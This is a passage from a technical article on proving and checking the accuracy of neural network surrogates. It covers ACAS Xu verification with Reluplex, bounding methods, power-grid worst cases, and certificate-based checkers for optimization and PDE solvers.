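Julian and colleagues first trained a single 2.4 MB network with about 600,000 weights. Training on squared error reproduced the scores well but often changed which advisory scored best, because the top two scores are frequently close. Where the table advised a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. They then increased the penalty on errors that could reverse the order of the scores, which raised the agreement to 90–94%. Over the whole table, the network's advisory differed from the table's at 2% of the points.

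The large network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the table into 45 parts by the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and trained a network of about 11,000 weights on each. Together the 45 networks take about as much memory as the large one, and they run slightly faster than the table. In simulations of 10 million encounters, the first set of 45 led to near collisions 25% more often than the table did. After two changes to the training, the rates were nearly equal, at 1.45 per 10,000 encounters for the networks and 1.47 for the table.

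A program can compare the networks with the table at all 120 million points, but a real encounter almost always falls between those points. The table-based system then uses the nearest stored point, while a network computes a value for the exact input. Checking every stored point and simulating millions of encounters still leaves most possible inputs untested.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

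Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, covered the inputs between test points. They studied an early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. For each property they wanted to prove, their program searched for an input that violated it. If the program proved that none existed, the property held for every input in the region being checked.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs, so Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it. These values can temporarily violate the ReLU function, and Reluplex corrects them as the search proceeds. After five corrections to the same neuron, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is active (its output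 equals its input) and one where it is inactive (its output is zero). Splitting on all 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, but Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split on only about 10% of them.

| Property | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are best) | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
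| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions, 42 networks each) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties about consistent advice in a region, each for one network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 36 refutations had two causes. In 35 of them, the second property itself was wrong. Katz and colleagues decided on reflection that these violations were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. The remaining refutation exposed a fault in the network. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory is "weak left", the network should either repeat "weak left" or report that it is clear of conflict, but Reluplex found an input where it did neither and contradicted the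 table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The 41 proofs of the first property took about 110 hours in total. Proof time depends heavily on the size of the input region. Around one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that shifting each input by up to 0.01 never changes the advisory, and 4 hours to prove the same for shifts of up to 0.1. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every network.

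These properties are coarse rules for particular regions. A network could satisfy all of them without matching the table everywhere, and could still give a poor advisory outside those regions. The properties also cover only single advisories. Checking whether the aircraft stay apart requires a model of how they move, which *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) combines with bounds on the networks' outputs.

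### How the methods work, on one small network

We can follow the main methods on a network with a single ReLU. Suppose that

g(x) = 0.5x + ReLU(x − 0.5)

replaces a solver that computes x² for x between 0 and 1. How large can its error be? An engineer who tests it at 0, 0.5 and 1 finds no error at all, since g gives exactly 0, 0.25 and 1.

**Interval bounds.** The simplest method passes a whole range of inputs through the formula. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the ReLU's output is between 0 and 0.5. The term 0.5x is also between 0 and 0.5, so g(x) is between 0 and 1. Since x² is also between 0 and 1, the two can differ by at most 1. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for g(x) and x² depending on the same x, so the bound has to cover impossible pairings such as g(1) = 1 with 0² = 0.

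**Linear relaxation.** A better method keeps track of x by placing each nonlinear function between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU is between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, l is −0.5 and u is 0.5, and α = 0.5 turns out to be the best choice. The ReLU's output is then between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x. Adding 0.5x puts g(x) between x − 0.25 and x. The function x² lies between the same two lines for x from 0 to 1, so it can differ from g(x) by at most 0.25. In a larger network, a program works out such lines for every neuron and combines them, layer by layer, into lines for the outputs. This is fast, but each neuron that may be either active or inactive adds some looseness.

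**Exact encoding.** A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. With one extra variable b, which must be 0 or 1, it can represent a ReLU without any looseness. The output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·b,  y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

If b is 0, these constraints force y to be 0 and z to be at most 0. If b is 1, they force y to equal z and z to be at least 0. The MILP solver searches for the input that maximizes the error or the violation of a limit. A network with 300 neurons has up to 300 of these binary variables, and the search can take a very long time.

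For g, exact encoding doesn't by itself improve the bound of 0.25, because the program still only restricts x² to between x − 0.25 and x. At x = 0.5, where g gives 0.25, this range allows x² to be as large as 0.5, a difference of 0.25.

**Splitting the input region.** Cutting the region at 0.5 tightens both descriptions. Below 0.5 the ReLU is inactive and g(x) = 0.5x. Above it the ReLU is active and g(x) = 1.5x − 0.5. In each half we can replace x² by its tangent at the midpoint c plus a remainder:

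x² = c² + 2c(x − c) + r, where r = (x − c)²

Every point in either half is within 0.25 of that half's midpoint, c, so r is between 0 and 0.0625. In the lower half, c is 0.25, so x² = 0.5x − 0.0625 + r. Subtracting this from g(x) gives 0.0625 − r, which is also between 0 and 0.0625. The upper half gives the same result. The network therefore never underestimates x² and never overestimates it by more than 0.0625. The overestimate is exactly 0.0625 at 0.25 and 0.75, where r is zero, so no smaller bound is possible.

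The bound depends on the sign of the remainder r. A program that used only |r| ≤ 0.0625, and so allowed negative values, would get a bound of 0.125.

Intervals also improve with splitting, but slowly. With 100 equal pieces they give a bound of 0.0775, still worse than the bound from straight lines with two pieces. This hardly matters for one input, but with five inputs, cutting each range into 100 pieces would produce 10 billion boxes.

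Current tools combine these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won this year's competition. It searches for the best slopes α, splits the problem where the bounds are too loose, and can add an exact encoding for smaller networks. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, because a verifier that is occasionally wrong is of little use. Even so, most of these tools assume that the network computes with exact numbers, when in practice it rounds them.

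### Proving agreement with known equations

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, do on a larger scale what we did for x². They take a function f that describes how a system changes, such as a jet engine or a spacecraft, and a network N trained to imitate it. They want to prove that

|fⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x)| ≤ ε for every output j and every x in the region

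Their program works as follows:

1. Divide the region into boxes. In each box, replace f by its first-order expansion at the centre, plus a range that is certain to contain the remainder.
2. Use a network verifier to search the box for an input where N could be more than ε away from f, given that range. If there is none, certify the box.
3. If the verifier finds such an input, calculate the true f there. If the error really exceeds ε, report a counterexample.
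4. Otherwise the expansion was too loose, so cut the box in two and repeat.

The program halves a box only along inputs that matter for the output it is checking. It also uses the sign of the remainder where f curves only one way, as we did above.

One of their test systems is a simplified jet engine with two variables, where dx/dt = −y − 1.5x² − 0.5x³ − 0.1 and dy/dt = 3x − y. For x and y between −1 and 1, they proved in 19 seconds that a network with three layers of 64 neurons is never off by more than 0.012, about 0.3% of the range of dx/dt. They proved a bound over the whole region for networks of this size on all ten test systems, taking at most 95 seconds each, with a seven-input spacecraft model taking the longest. The previous method, which gives the nonlinear equations directly to the general-purpose solver dReal, finished only two of the ten within an hour. One of these was a water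 tank, which took 459 seconds with the previous method and 0.56 seconds with the new one.

The bound ε can also be used to prove safety. As long as the real system remains in the certified region, it behaves like the network plus a disturbance no larger than ε. If an engineer can prove that the network's model of the engine stays within safe limits under every such disturbance, then solutions of the original equations that remain in that region stay within those limits too.

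Mathiesen and colleagues also checked a network that predicts the next 50 states of a small system from its starting point. Its mean squared error on held-out data was only 0.002. With an allowed error of 0.1, the program certified 99.03% of the region and found 29 violations in 163 seconds. All 29 came from two starting points near one corner of the region, where training examples are often scarce. A designer can use the network inside the certified boxes and a trusted method everywhere else.

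The main obstacle is bounding the reference. A program can bound the remainder of a few written equations, but an industrial simulation may solve millions of equations by repeated approximation, and nobody has straight-line bounds for the whole calculation. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that a limit on how fast f can change would be enough, though the resulting bounds are loose. Someone would still have to establish that limit, which running the simulator on samples can't do.

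### Stress and braking distance

Ducoffe and colleagues had no such description of the simulator for the stress networks at Airbus, so they instead checked the 5% stability rule around each of 1,000 test points. This check requires only the network.

Ducoffe and colleagues used three methods, in increasing order of computing time. They first ran an adversarial attack, which searches for violations of the rule by following the slope of the network's output. Finding a violation refutes the rule, but failing to find one does not prove it. They then applied CROWN, a linear relaxation method that can prove the rule but not refute it, and used a MILP to check the remaining points.

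| | Network trained for 2 passes | Network trained for 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by linear relaxation | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by MILP | 4 | 23 |
| Total time | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time with MILP alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The methods settled all 1,000 points for both networks, even though the problem has 216 inputs. The network with more training was harder to verify, and the 23 points left for the MILP took almost all of the 320 seconds. Ducoffe and colleagues are working on networks that satisfy the rule more often, and expect the proofs to take longer as attacks settle fewer points.

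These proofs cover every input in 1,000 small boxes and none outside them. Even if each box covered half the range of every load, together they would fill less than one part in 10⁶¹ of the full region. Real loads vary together and occupy only a small part of that region, so this fraction somewhat understates how much of the realistic range the proofs cover. Still, the proofs are closer to a very thorough test at 1,000 points than to a guarantee for the aircraft. They also don't establish that any predicted stress is right, since a network that always predicted the same 81 numbers would pass.

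The Airbus braking-distance network is a better candidate for proof because it has fewer inputs and a natural one-sided requirement. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial given at Airbus, uses it to explain abstract interpretation. This method from software verification runs a program on sets of values instead of single ones, using techniques such as interval bounds and linear relaxations. A safety property limits the output for each input, for example by requiring that the network never predict less than a minimum distance. A hypersafety property relates two or more runs of the network. Examples include the 5% stability rule and a rule that a wetter runway must never shorten the predicted distance.

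### Worst cases in a power grid

Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem. Given the demand at every point of the grid, they look for the cheapest combination of generator outputs that doesn't overload a generator or a line. Neural networks can predict the answer about 100 times faster than a solver computes it, but their predictions may break these limits. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated how large the violations could be.

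One study used DC optimal power flow, a simplified version of optimal power flow in which all the equations are linear, and encoded the trained network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) with demand as a variable. The MILP solver then searches the entire range of demands for the largest violation of a limit. When it finishes, it returns the demand that causes this violation and a proof that no demand in that range causes a larger one.

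Venzke and colleagues could also prove how far the network's answer can be from the solver's. A point is optimal for a linear problem if and only if it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which can be added to the same MILP. The MILP then compares the network's answer with the true optimum at every demand, without running the solver. Power flow is unusual in that its reference solution is as easy to encode as the network.

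The method was tested on grids with up to 300 buses (connection points). The proven worst cases were up to ten times as large as those in the training and test data. They occurred at the edges of the range of demands, where a network has examples on only one side. Training the network on a wider range of demands than it would meet in use reduced them.

To make the MILP smaller, Venzke and colleagues fixed every neuron that was always active, or always inactive, on the training and test data. If other demands in the region make such a neuron switch, the MILP leaves out those demands and may miss the worst case. The result is a strict guarantee only if separate bounds show that the fixed neurons never switch in the region.

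A proven worst case can also be too large to be useful. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) tried to reduce it by adding violations of the generator limits to the training loss. This cut the worst violation of those limits by at least 25%, and penalizing large violations more heavily cut it by at least another 20%. For networks trained in the second way, the cost of the answer could still be up to 6% from the optimum on a grid with 39 buses, 9% with 118 and 45% with 162. An operator might accept a 6% gap but is unlikely to accept one of 45%.

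Real grids carry alternating current, whose equations are nonlinear. According to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), adding these equations to the MILP often makes it too hard to solve, so exact methods usually handle only moderately sized networks with linear limits. The paper instead uses linear relaxation with splitting, which is fast enough to repeat during training. Training can then reduce the proven bound as well as the violations in the examples.

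### Residuals over a whole region

If the reference is a differential equation, a proof can use the equation directly, without the solver. A physics-informed network takes a position and a time and returns the solution at that point, for example the temperature. Training reduces the residual of the equation at a sample of points.

*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) objects that the residual may be much larger between those points. Its method, ∂-CROWN, bounds the residual at every point of the region after training. The residual contains derivatives of the network, such as the ∇²T of the heat equation, and the chain rule turns each one into a formula with the same weights. ∂-CROWN bounds these formulas with straight lines, much as other tools bound the network itself. The activation function has to be smooth, because a ReLU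 network is made of flat pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

They obtained tight bounds for networks that solve four equations, including Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow) and an equation for a substance that spreads through a porous material and sticks to it. These networks have only a few inputs, so splitting the region is practical. However, each network usually represents a single solution. A surrogate that has to work for any heat source also takes the source as input, often as hundreds of numbers, which makes splitting much harder.

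Eiras and colleagues compare the largest residual with the tolerance of a numerical solver. This is reasonable, but *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that controlling the error also depends on the stability of the equation, meaning how strongly a small disturbance affects its solution. A bound on the residual over the whole region removes the doubt about sampling, but someone still has to establish how stable the equation is.

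### Proving that a student matches its teacher

Distillation rarely comes with a specification. It is still possible to prove that the student and its teacher never differ by more than a stated amount:

|S(x) − T(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region

Researchers sometimes call such networks approximately bisimilar, a term from control theory for two systems whose outputs stay close when they receive the same inputs.

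A proof that a student network stays close to its teacher has to compare the two at the same input. If both outputs range from 0 to 1, bounding each network separately and subtracting the results allows a difference of up to 1, even when the networks are identical. Comparing them is easiest when they have the same layout, as when the student is a copy of the teacher with rounded weights. Suppose a neuron in the teacher computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 3) and its copy computes ReLU(1.98x₁ − x₂ − 3), with x₁ between 0 and 4 and x₂ between 0 and 2. Separate bounds allow the outputs to differ by 5. But the values before the ReLU differ by only 0.02x₁, which is at most 0.08, and a ReLU never increases a difference. A program can track such differences from layer to layer.

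A distilled student usually has a different layout from its teacher, and the proof then takes more computation. Mathiesen and colleagues trained two networks to predict the next state of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations. The teacher has five layers of 1,024 neurons, with 4.2 million weights and biases, and the student has five layers of 128, with 67,000. They treated the teacher as the function f, used CROWN to place linear bounds around it in each box, and proved that the student stays within 0.6 of it, or 1% of the width of the region. The proof took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes on a desktop processor, although the networks have only three inputs. It covers a single time step, and a chaotic system can quickly amplify a difference of 0.6.

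A bound on the difference between the student and the teacher lets engineers apply existing evidence about the teacher to the student, while a proof about the student alone covers only the properties that someone wrote down. If they have shown that the teacher's output never exceeds 95, and ε is 2, the student's output never exceeds 97. If they have measured the teacher's error in expensive experiments, they don't need to repeat them, because the student's error in the same conditions is at most ε larger, though the student also inherits the teacher's faults.

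When the output is a choice, as in ACAS Xu, and each score can change by up to ε, the best advisory is certain to remain the best only if it leads the second best by more than 2ε. Julian and colleagues found that the top two scores are very close in many situations in the ACAS Xu table, so a proof that the score errors are small would still not guarantee the correct advisory in those situations.

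Such proofs have also lacked a common format. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification problems, couldn't express properties that involve several networks. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express them and also allows nonlinear operations. Developers can now state both comparisons, student with teacher and network with equation, in a form that different tools can read, though not every tool supports all of version 2.0 yet.

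## The case for checking each answer as it is produced

Trying to prove that a network is right for every possible input can take days and may end in a counterexample. An engineer with one answer needs to know only whether that answer is good enough, which is often much easier to establish. Those who favour checking therefore treat the network as untrusted and have a small separate program check each answer, so that the system uses only the answers that pass.

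### Answers that come with evidence

The idea of checking each answer as it is produced comes from ordinary software. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues surveyed programs that return a certificate with every answer. They knew of more than a hundred such algorithms.

Suppose a program has to split a group of people into two teams so that no two people who dislike each other are on the same team. If it answers only "impossible", the user can't check this without solving the problem again. A certifying program supplies evidence for either answer. If a split exists, it returns the two teams, and the checker confirms that each pair who dislike each other are on different teams. If no split exists, it returns a ring with an odd number of people in which each person and the next dislike each other. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible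 with an odd number of people. The user can check this evidence without knowing how the program found the ring, or why there is always one when no split exists.

A checker can be used on every input, including those that arrive in service, whereas a test can only use inputs whose correct answers are known. The checker is also often short enough to prove correct, even when a formal proof of the complicated program it checks may be impractical. McConnell and colleagues also cite experience with LEDA, a library of algorithms. Its developers had tested it extensively, yet at least two of its major programs were wrong when first released. They later rewrote many of the programs to supply certificates.

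The checker has to cover the whole specification. For a sorting program, it isn't enough to check that the output is in order, because the program may have lost some of the items.

None of this depends on how the program found its answer, so a network can take the program's place. The main difference is that even a good network will sometimes fail the check, which a correct program never does. If a fallback is available, a failed check only causes a delay.

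### Why a small residual is not enough

If a network replaces an equation solver, the obvious check is to compute the residual of its answer, but a small residual doesn't always mean a small error. Two equations are enough to show this:

x₁ = 1 and 0.01x₂ = 0.01

In matrix form, A = diag(1, 0.01) and b = (1, 0.01), and the solution is (1, 1). The guess (1, 0) has the residual b − Ax = (0, 0.01), whose size is only 0.01, but the guess is off by 1. The guess (0.99, 1) also has a residual of size 0.01 but is off by 0.01.

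To get a bound on the error e, we can use the fact that Ae equals the residual r. Multiplying by this matrix shrinks a vector at most by the factor λ, the smallest eigenvalue of A, so

‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / λ

Here λ is 0.01, and the bound is 0.01/0.01 = 1 for both guesses. It is exact for the first guess and a hundred times too large for the second, but it is never too small.

Physical problems behave in the same way. Take a heated rod of length 1 and conductivity 1, with fixed temperatures at its ends. A smooth error of 1 degree in the shape of sin(πx) and a ripple of 0.01 degrees in the shape of sin(10πx) leave residuals of the same size. The smallest eigenvalue for this rod is π², so dividing the size of the residual by π² gives an upper limit on the error. For a complicated object, finding the smallest eigenvalue can take longer than solving the equations, but any proven positive lower limit on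 it can be used instead.

Sometimes the factor is easy to find. McConnell and colleagues check 1.58 as an approximation to the square root of 2.5. Its square is 2.4964, which is 0.0036 too small. The error in 1.58 is exactly 0.0036 divided by (√2.5 + 1.58). The checker can bound this error without knowing the true square root, because √2.5 is more than 1 and so the error is less than 0.0036/2.58, or about 0.0014.

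### A price that proves a schedule is nearly optimal

An optimization answer needs a different kind of check, because no equation shows directly whether a cheaper answer exists. Suppose a grid has to supply 100 units of power. Generator one can produce up to 60 units at 20 each, and generator two up to 100 units at 50 each. A network proposes 55 units from the first and 45 from the second, at a cost of 3,350. The checker can easily confirm that this schedule meets the demand and respects both limits. To find out how much a better schedule could save, it needs a lower bound on the cost of every schedule.

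The network can supply one by also proposing a price, say 49 a unit. Imagine that the grid could buy any missing power from outside, or sell any surplus, at this price. The lowest possible cost can't go up, because the grid could still buy and sell nothing. The imaginary problem is also much easier, since we can decide about each generator separately. Buying all 100 units costs 4,900. Each unit from generator one saves 29, so it should produce all 60. Generator two costs more than the price, so it should stay off. No schedule can therefore cost less than

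4,900 − 60 × 29 = 3,160

This proves that the proposal costs at most 190 more than the optimum. The best schedule is 60 and 40, at a cost of 3,200, so the proposal actually costs 150 more.

Any price gives a valid bound. A price of 50 gives 3,200, the exact optimum, while a price of 20 gives only 2,000. A badly trained network can therefore loosen the bound but cannot make it false. This is an example of linear programming duality, which McConnell and colleagues describe as a general technique for designing certificates.

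*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes such a system for models of the European transmission grid. One network proposes a schedule and another proposes prices. Simple corrections then make both obey their constraints. For instance, if the schedule falls short of demand, every generator moves the same fraction of the way to its upper limit. The system returns the schedule if the gap between the schedule's cost and the lower bound from the prices is within a chosen tolerance, and otherwise calls a solver. Training reduced this gap directly, so it needed no solved examples.

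The largest grid had 1,445 generators and 16,049 lines. Klamkin and colleagues ran 240,000 cases, enough to simulate one day hour by hour in 10,000 scenarios. The solver took 711 seconds on 24 processors, while the networks took 0.64 seconds on a graphics processor. With a guaranteed gap of at most 2%, the whole system was 1,113 times faster than the solver. At 1% it was 925 times faster, and at 0.5% only 64 times. If the cases sent to the solver took about as long to solve as the rest, these speedups imply that there were at most a few dozen of them at 1% and about 3,500 at 0.5%.

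The tolerance is best chosen before training. These networks had a target gap of 1%, and gaps already below that had no effect on training. On the smallest grid, such networks gave a speed-up factor of 1,783 at a tolerance of 1% but only 1.9 at 0.5%.

This comparison is fairer than most that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed. The solver adds a line's limit to the problem only when a schedule breaks it. On the largest grid, this made it about 250 times faster than a standard formulation. The solver's time also assumes perfect use of all 24 processors. However, the solver finds the exact optimum, while the system with the networks may stop 1% short of it. Training took 70 minutes, about as long as the solver needs for six such batches.

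Checking each answer makes it possible to use a network that could not be proven reliable in advance. Klamkin and colleagues cite earlier networks for this problem whose average gap was under 1% but whose worst-case gap was above 100%. Requiring a proof that covers every demand would rule out such a network, even if the bad cases almost never occurred, while a checker rejects only the bad answers.

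The checker also rejects some good answers. In the two-generator example, the schedule (59, 41) costs 3,230, only 0.9% above the optimum. With a price of 49, the checker can prove only that the gap is at most 2.2%, so with a tolerance of 2% it would reject this schedule and pass the problem to the solver.

The guarantee also covers only the cost as the model defines it. The model allows a line to be overloaded but adds a large penalty to the cost. An operator who can't accept any overload also has to check the line flows, which is easy once the schedule is known.

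The equations for alternating current are harder because the problem is no longer convex. The lower bound must come from a relaxed problem, which allows every possible solution and some impossible ones. *PGLearn* (2025), a toolkit by the same three researchers, includes relaxed solutions that can serve as certificates, and *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes networks that produce them. The relaxed optimum may cost less than the real one. If the real optimum costs 3,200 and the relaxed one 3,100, even the best schedule will appear to be up to 100 too expensive.

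### Bounding an error with two wrong answers

Engineers had error bounds for fast approximate models of physical systems before they used networks as such models. A reduced-basis method solves an equation in full for a few settings, such as a few values of a material's conductivity, and approximates the solution for any other setting as a mixture of the stored ones. The certified version also computes the residual of the mixture and divides it by a stability constant, which has the same role as the smallest eigenvalue above. If a lower limit on this constant is available for the whole range of settings, every answer comes with a proven error bound for little extra computation.

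In these methods the same program produces the answer and the bound, so one bug could make both wrong. Dovelos (2026), in *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*, uses separate programs for the two. Pulsed field ablation is a heart treatment that kills tissue with a strong electric field. The simulation computes the voltage u around an electrode by solving ∇·(σ∇u) = 0, where σ is the conductivity. The checker uses the hypercircle theorem (Prager and Synge, 1947), which doesn't need a stability constant.

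In the exact solution, the currents follow from a voltage that has the correct values at the electrodes, and charge is conserved. A certificate contains two approximations, a voltage v that satisfies the first condition exactly and a divergence-free current F, which satisfies the second exactly. If both approximations were perfect, the current σ∇v would equal F. The difference between σ∇v and F bounds the error of each approximation.

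In one example circuit, one volt drives a current through a 1-ohm resistor and then through two 2-ohm resistors in parallel. Suppose a neural network guesses that the voltage at the junction is 0.4 volts, when it is really 0.5, and separately guesses the three currents.

| Current in amps | Implied by the guessed voltage | True | Guessed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-ohm resistor | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
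| First 2-ohm resistor | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Second 2-ohm resistor | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The guessed voltage implies that 0.6 amps flow into the junction and only 0.4 flow out, so the currents don't balance. The directly guessed currents balance, but they would require 0.6 volts across one of the 2-ohm resistors and 0.4 across the other, even though both connect the same two points.

To measure how far apart two sets of currents are, we square each difference, multiply it by the resistance and add up the results. By this measure the two guesses are 0.03 apart. The first guess is 0.02 from the truth and the second is 0.01 from it, and the two errors add up to exactly 0.03. The theorem says that this always happens, as with the squared sides of a right-angled triangle:

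‖σ∇v − σ∇u‖² + ‖σ∇u − F‖² = ‖σ∇v − F‖²

The checker can calculate the right-hand side without knowing u, and neither guess can be further from the truth than that.

The two guesses also bound the resistance of the whole circuit. Any wrong voltage that obeys the first rule gives too high a power. The guess here gives 0.52 watts, so the resistance is at least 1/0.52 = 1.92 ohms. The guessed currents use 0.51 watts to carry 0.5 amps, so the resistance is at most 0.51/0.5² = 2.04 ohms, and the true value is 2 ohms. These bounds tighten quickly as the guesses improve. In the heart simulation, fields with an error of about one part in 10,000 give the impedance (the resistance between electrode and ground) to about one part in 100 million.

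A network can satisfy the second rule exactly by predicting a stream function, from which the checker calculates the current. A current calculated this way always conserves charge, however bad the prediction. The checker compares the boundary values with the specification, then calculates the integrals in ball arithmetic, which keeps a bound on the rounding error of every number. The specification and checker together take about 1,000 lines of Python.

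Certificates can cover a range of settings. If two pairs of voltage and current satisfy the rules, any mixture of them does too. Dovelos mixed certificates to prove that the depth of killed tissue in his model lies between 3.50 and 3.75 mm for every ratio of blood to tissue conductivity from 1.7 to 3.75. This depth is based on the average field in small rings of tissue, so results at single points may differ.

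### Five planted bugs

Dovelos then applied the checker to programs other than his own in the November preprint *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026). He planted five one-line bugs in a correct solver and compared the checker with the usual mesh study, which refines the mesh to see whether the answer converges. The correct answer was an impedance of 93.95 ohms.

| Bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Result of the check |
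|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | Wrong boundary values |
| Only the bottom face of the electrode driven | 390.9 | Wrong boundary values |
| Tissue and blood conductivities swapped | 136.7 | Outside the proven range, 88.62–93.98 |
| A factor for the circular geometry missing | 0.393 | Outside the proven range, 40.34–93.98 |
| A factor of 2π missing in the current | 590.0 | Outside the proven range, 93.90–93.98 |

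All five answers converged as the mesh became finer, so all five would have passed a mesh study. A mesh study only compares a solver's answers on different meshes, and a solver for the wrong equations will converge to the wrong answer. The insulated boundary is the hardest bug to notice because its answer is only about 0.2% off. The checker caught it by comparing the boundary values with the specification.

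Dovelos also asked language models to write three solvers. The checker proved that one was correct to within 0.1%, and another crashed. The third never solved the equations and returned a value below 0.0001 ohms, but its answer also converged. The checker produced the same bounds for FEniCSx, a widely used simulation package, as for Dovelos's own solver when FEniCSx supplied both fields on the same grid.

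### The same check on neural surrogates

The first surrogates Dovelos tested were small networks built on a reduced basis. Each predicts how to combine 6 or 12 patterns extracted from full solutions, for both the voltage and the stream function. One network takes the ratio of blood to tissue conductivity as input, and the other also takes the electrode's length. He compared their proven intervals for the impedance with 90% conformal intervals calibrated on 20 or 24 held-out cases from the training range.

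| | Inside the training range | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 18 | 14 |
| Proven interval contains the true value | 18 | 14 |
| Width of the proven interval | At most 0.0021% | 0.3–25% |
| Conformal interval contains the true value | 17 | 0 |

Outside the training range, the errors were at least nine times the half-width of the conformal interval. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply there, but the interval stayed as narrow as it was inside the range, so a user would have no sign that anything was wrong. The proven interval became wider and still contained the true value.

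One of the networks also predicted the impedance directly. These predictions were off by up to 0.9% inside the training range and by 19–140% outside it, and the checker refuted them in all 12 tests. The impedance calculated from the predicted fields was much more accurate.

These networks are a favourable case because every field they predict is a mixture of realistic patterns. They may also be unnecessary. Dovelos notes that once the patterns are available, an ordinary reduced-basis calculation with 12 of them would produce a certificate without any network.

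He had much less success with Fourier neural operators, a popular kind of network that here predicts a separate value at every grid point. In one test, half of the predicted voltages were within 0.36 millivolts of the truth, on a scale of 1 volt. Every interval was valid but at least 1,000 times as wide as the impedance. Near the electrode's edges, the grid cells are only a nanometre wide. If the error changes by 0.1 millivolts across such a cell, it creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per metre. The bound depends on the field, so these small voltage errors make the intervals very wide.

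This was partly due to the networks themselves. The impedance calculated from their predicted voltages was 98–99% too low, so they were useless for that purpose despite their small average error. Dovelos narrowed the intervals about tenfold by training on the energy of the error instead of the voltages. Projecting the original predictions onto the 12 patterns worked better, but the intervals were still between 0.16 and 4 times as wide as the impedance. He hadn't tuned these networks, and a better one might do well.

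In another experiment, a network predicted voltages on an even grid with a spacing of 0.2 mm, and he transferred them to the checker's finer grid. The resulting bounds were also useless, but so were the bounds for the correct solution when he sampled it on the same even grid. An answer can therefore fail a check because it lacks detail that the checker needs, even if every number in it is right.

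All these results come from a preprint by one author, on one linear, steady problem with a simple geometry. His solver and checker share the code that finds the boundary points, so the check could miss a mistake in that code. The theorem is well established and extends to some nonlinear materials, but the experiments don't show how often such a checker would give useful bounds in other applications.

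### Problems that change over time

Damircheli (2026), in *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems*, a preprint from October, attempts something harder. In these problems a solution evolves over time but can't cross a given limit, as when ice melts or a membrane presses against a rigid object. The network predicts the solution, its flux and the force that the obstacle exerts. If the predicted solution crosses the limit anywhere, a correction moves it back. For a material with conductivity 1, the bound is then

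(flux error)² ≤ ‖S‖² + ‖I‖² + 2D + C‖R‖²

S is the difference between the predicted flux and the flux that the predicted solution implies, and I is the error at the starting time. D measures force predicted where there is no contact, and R is the residual of the main equation. The constant C depends on the size and shape of the region. For a rod of length 1, C is 1/π², so multiplying by C is the same as dividing by the heated rod's smallest eigenvalue.

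For a melting problem in one dimension, Damircheli proved that the flux error was at most 26% of the size of the true flux, and the actual error was about 20%. For an expanding disk in two dimensions, the proven limits were 28–34% and the actual errors were about 8%. For an expanding ellipse, the best proven limit on the error in the solution's slope was 65%, above the target of 50%. On a problem with no known exact solution, the networks were too inaccurate for a proof to establish any useful accuracy.

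Few engineers would accept an error of 30%. The bounds also don't cover the position of the melting front, which engineers often want to know. Checking each two-dimensional network took between 1.9 and 4.7 hours, and each network represents only one solution. Such checks are still far from practical for a surrogate that has to give a new answer every second.

### What a check costs

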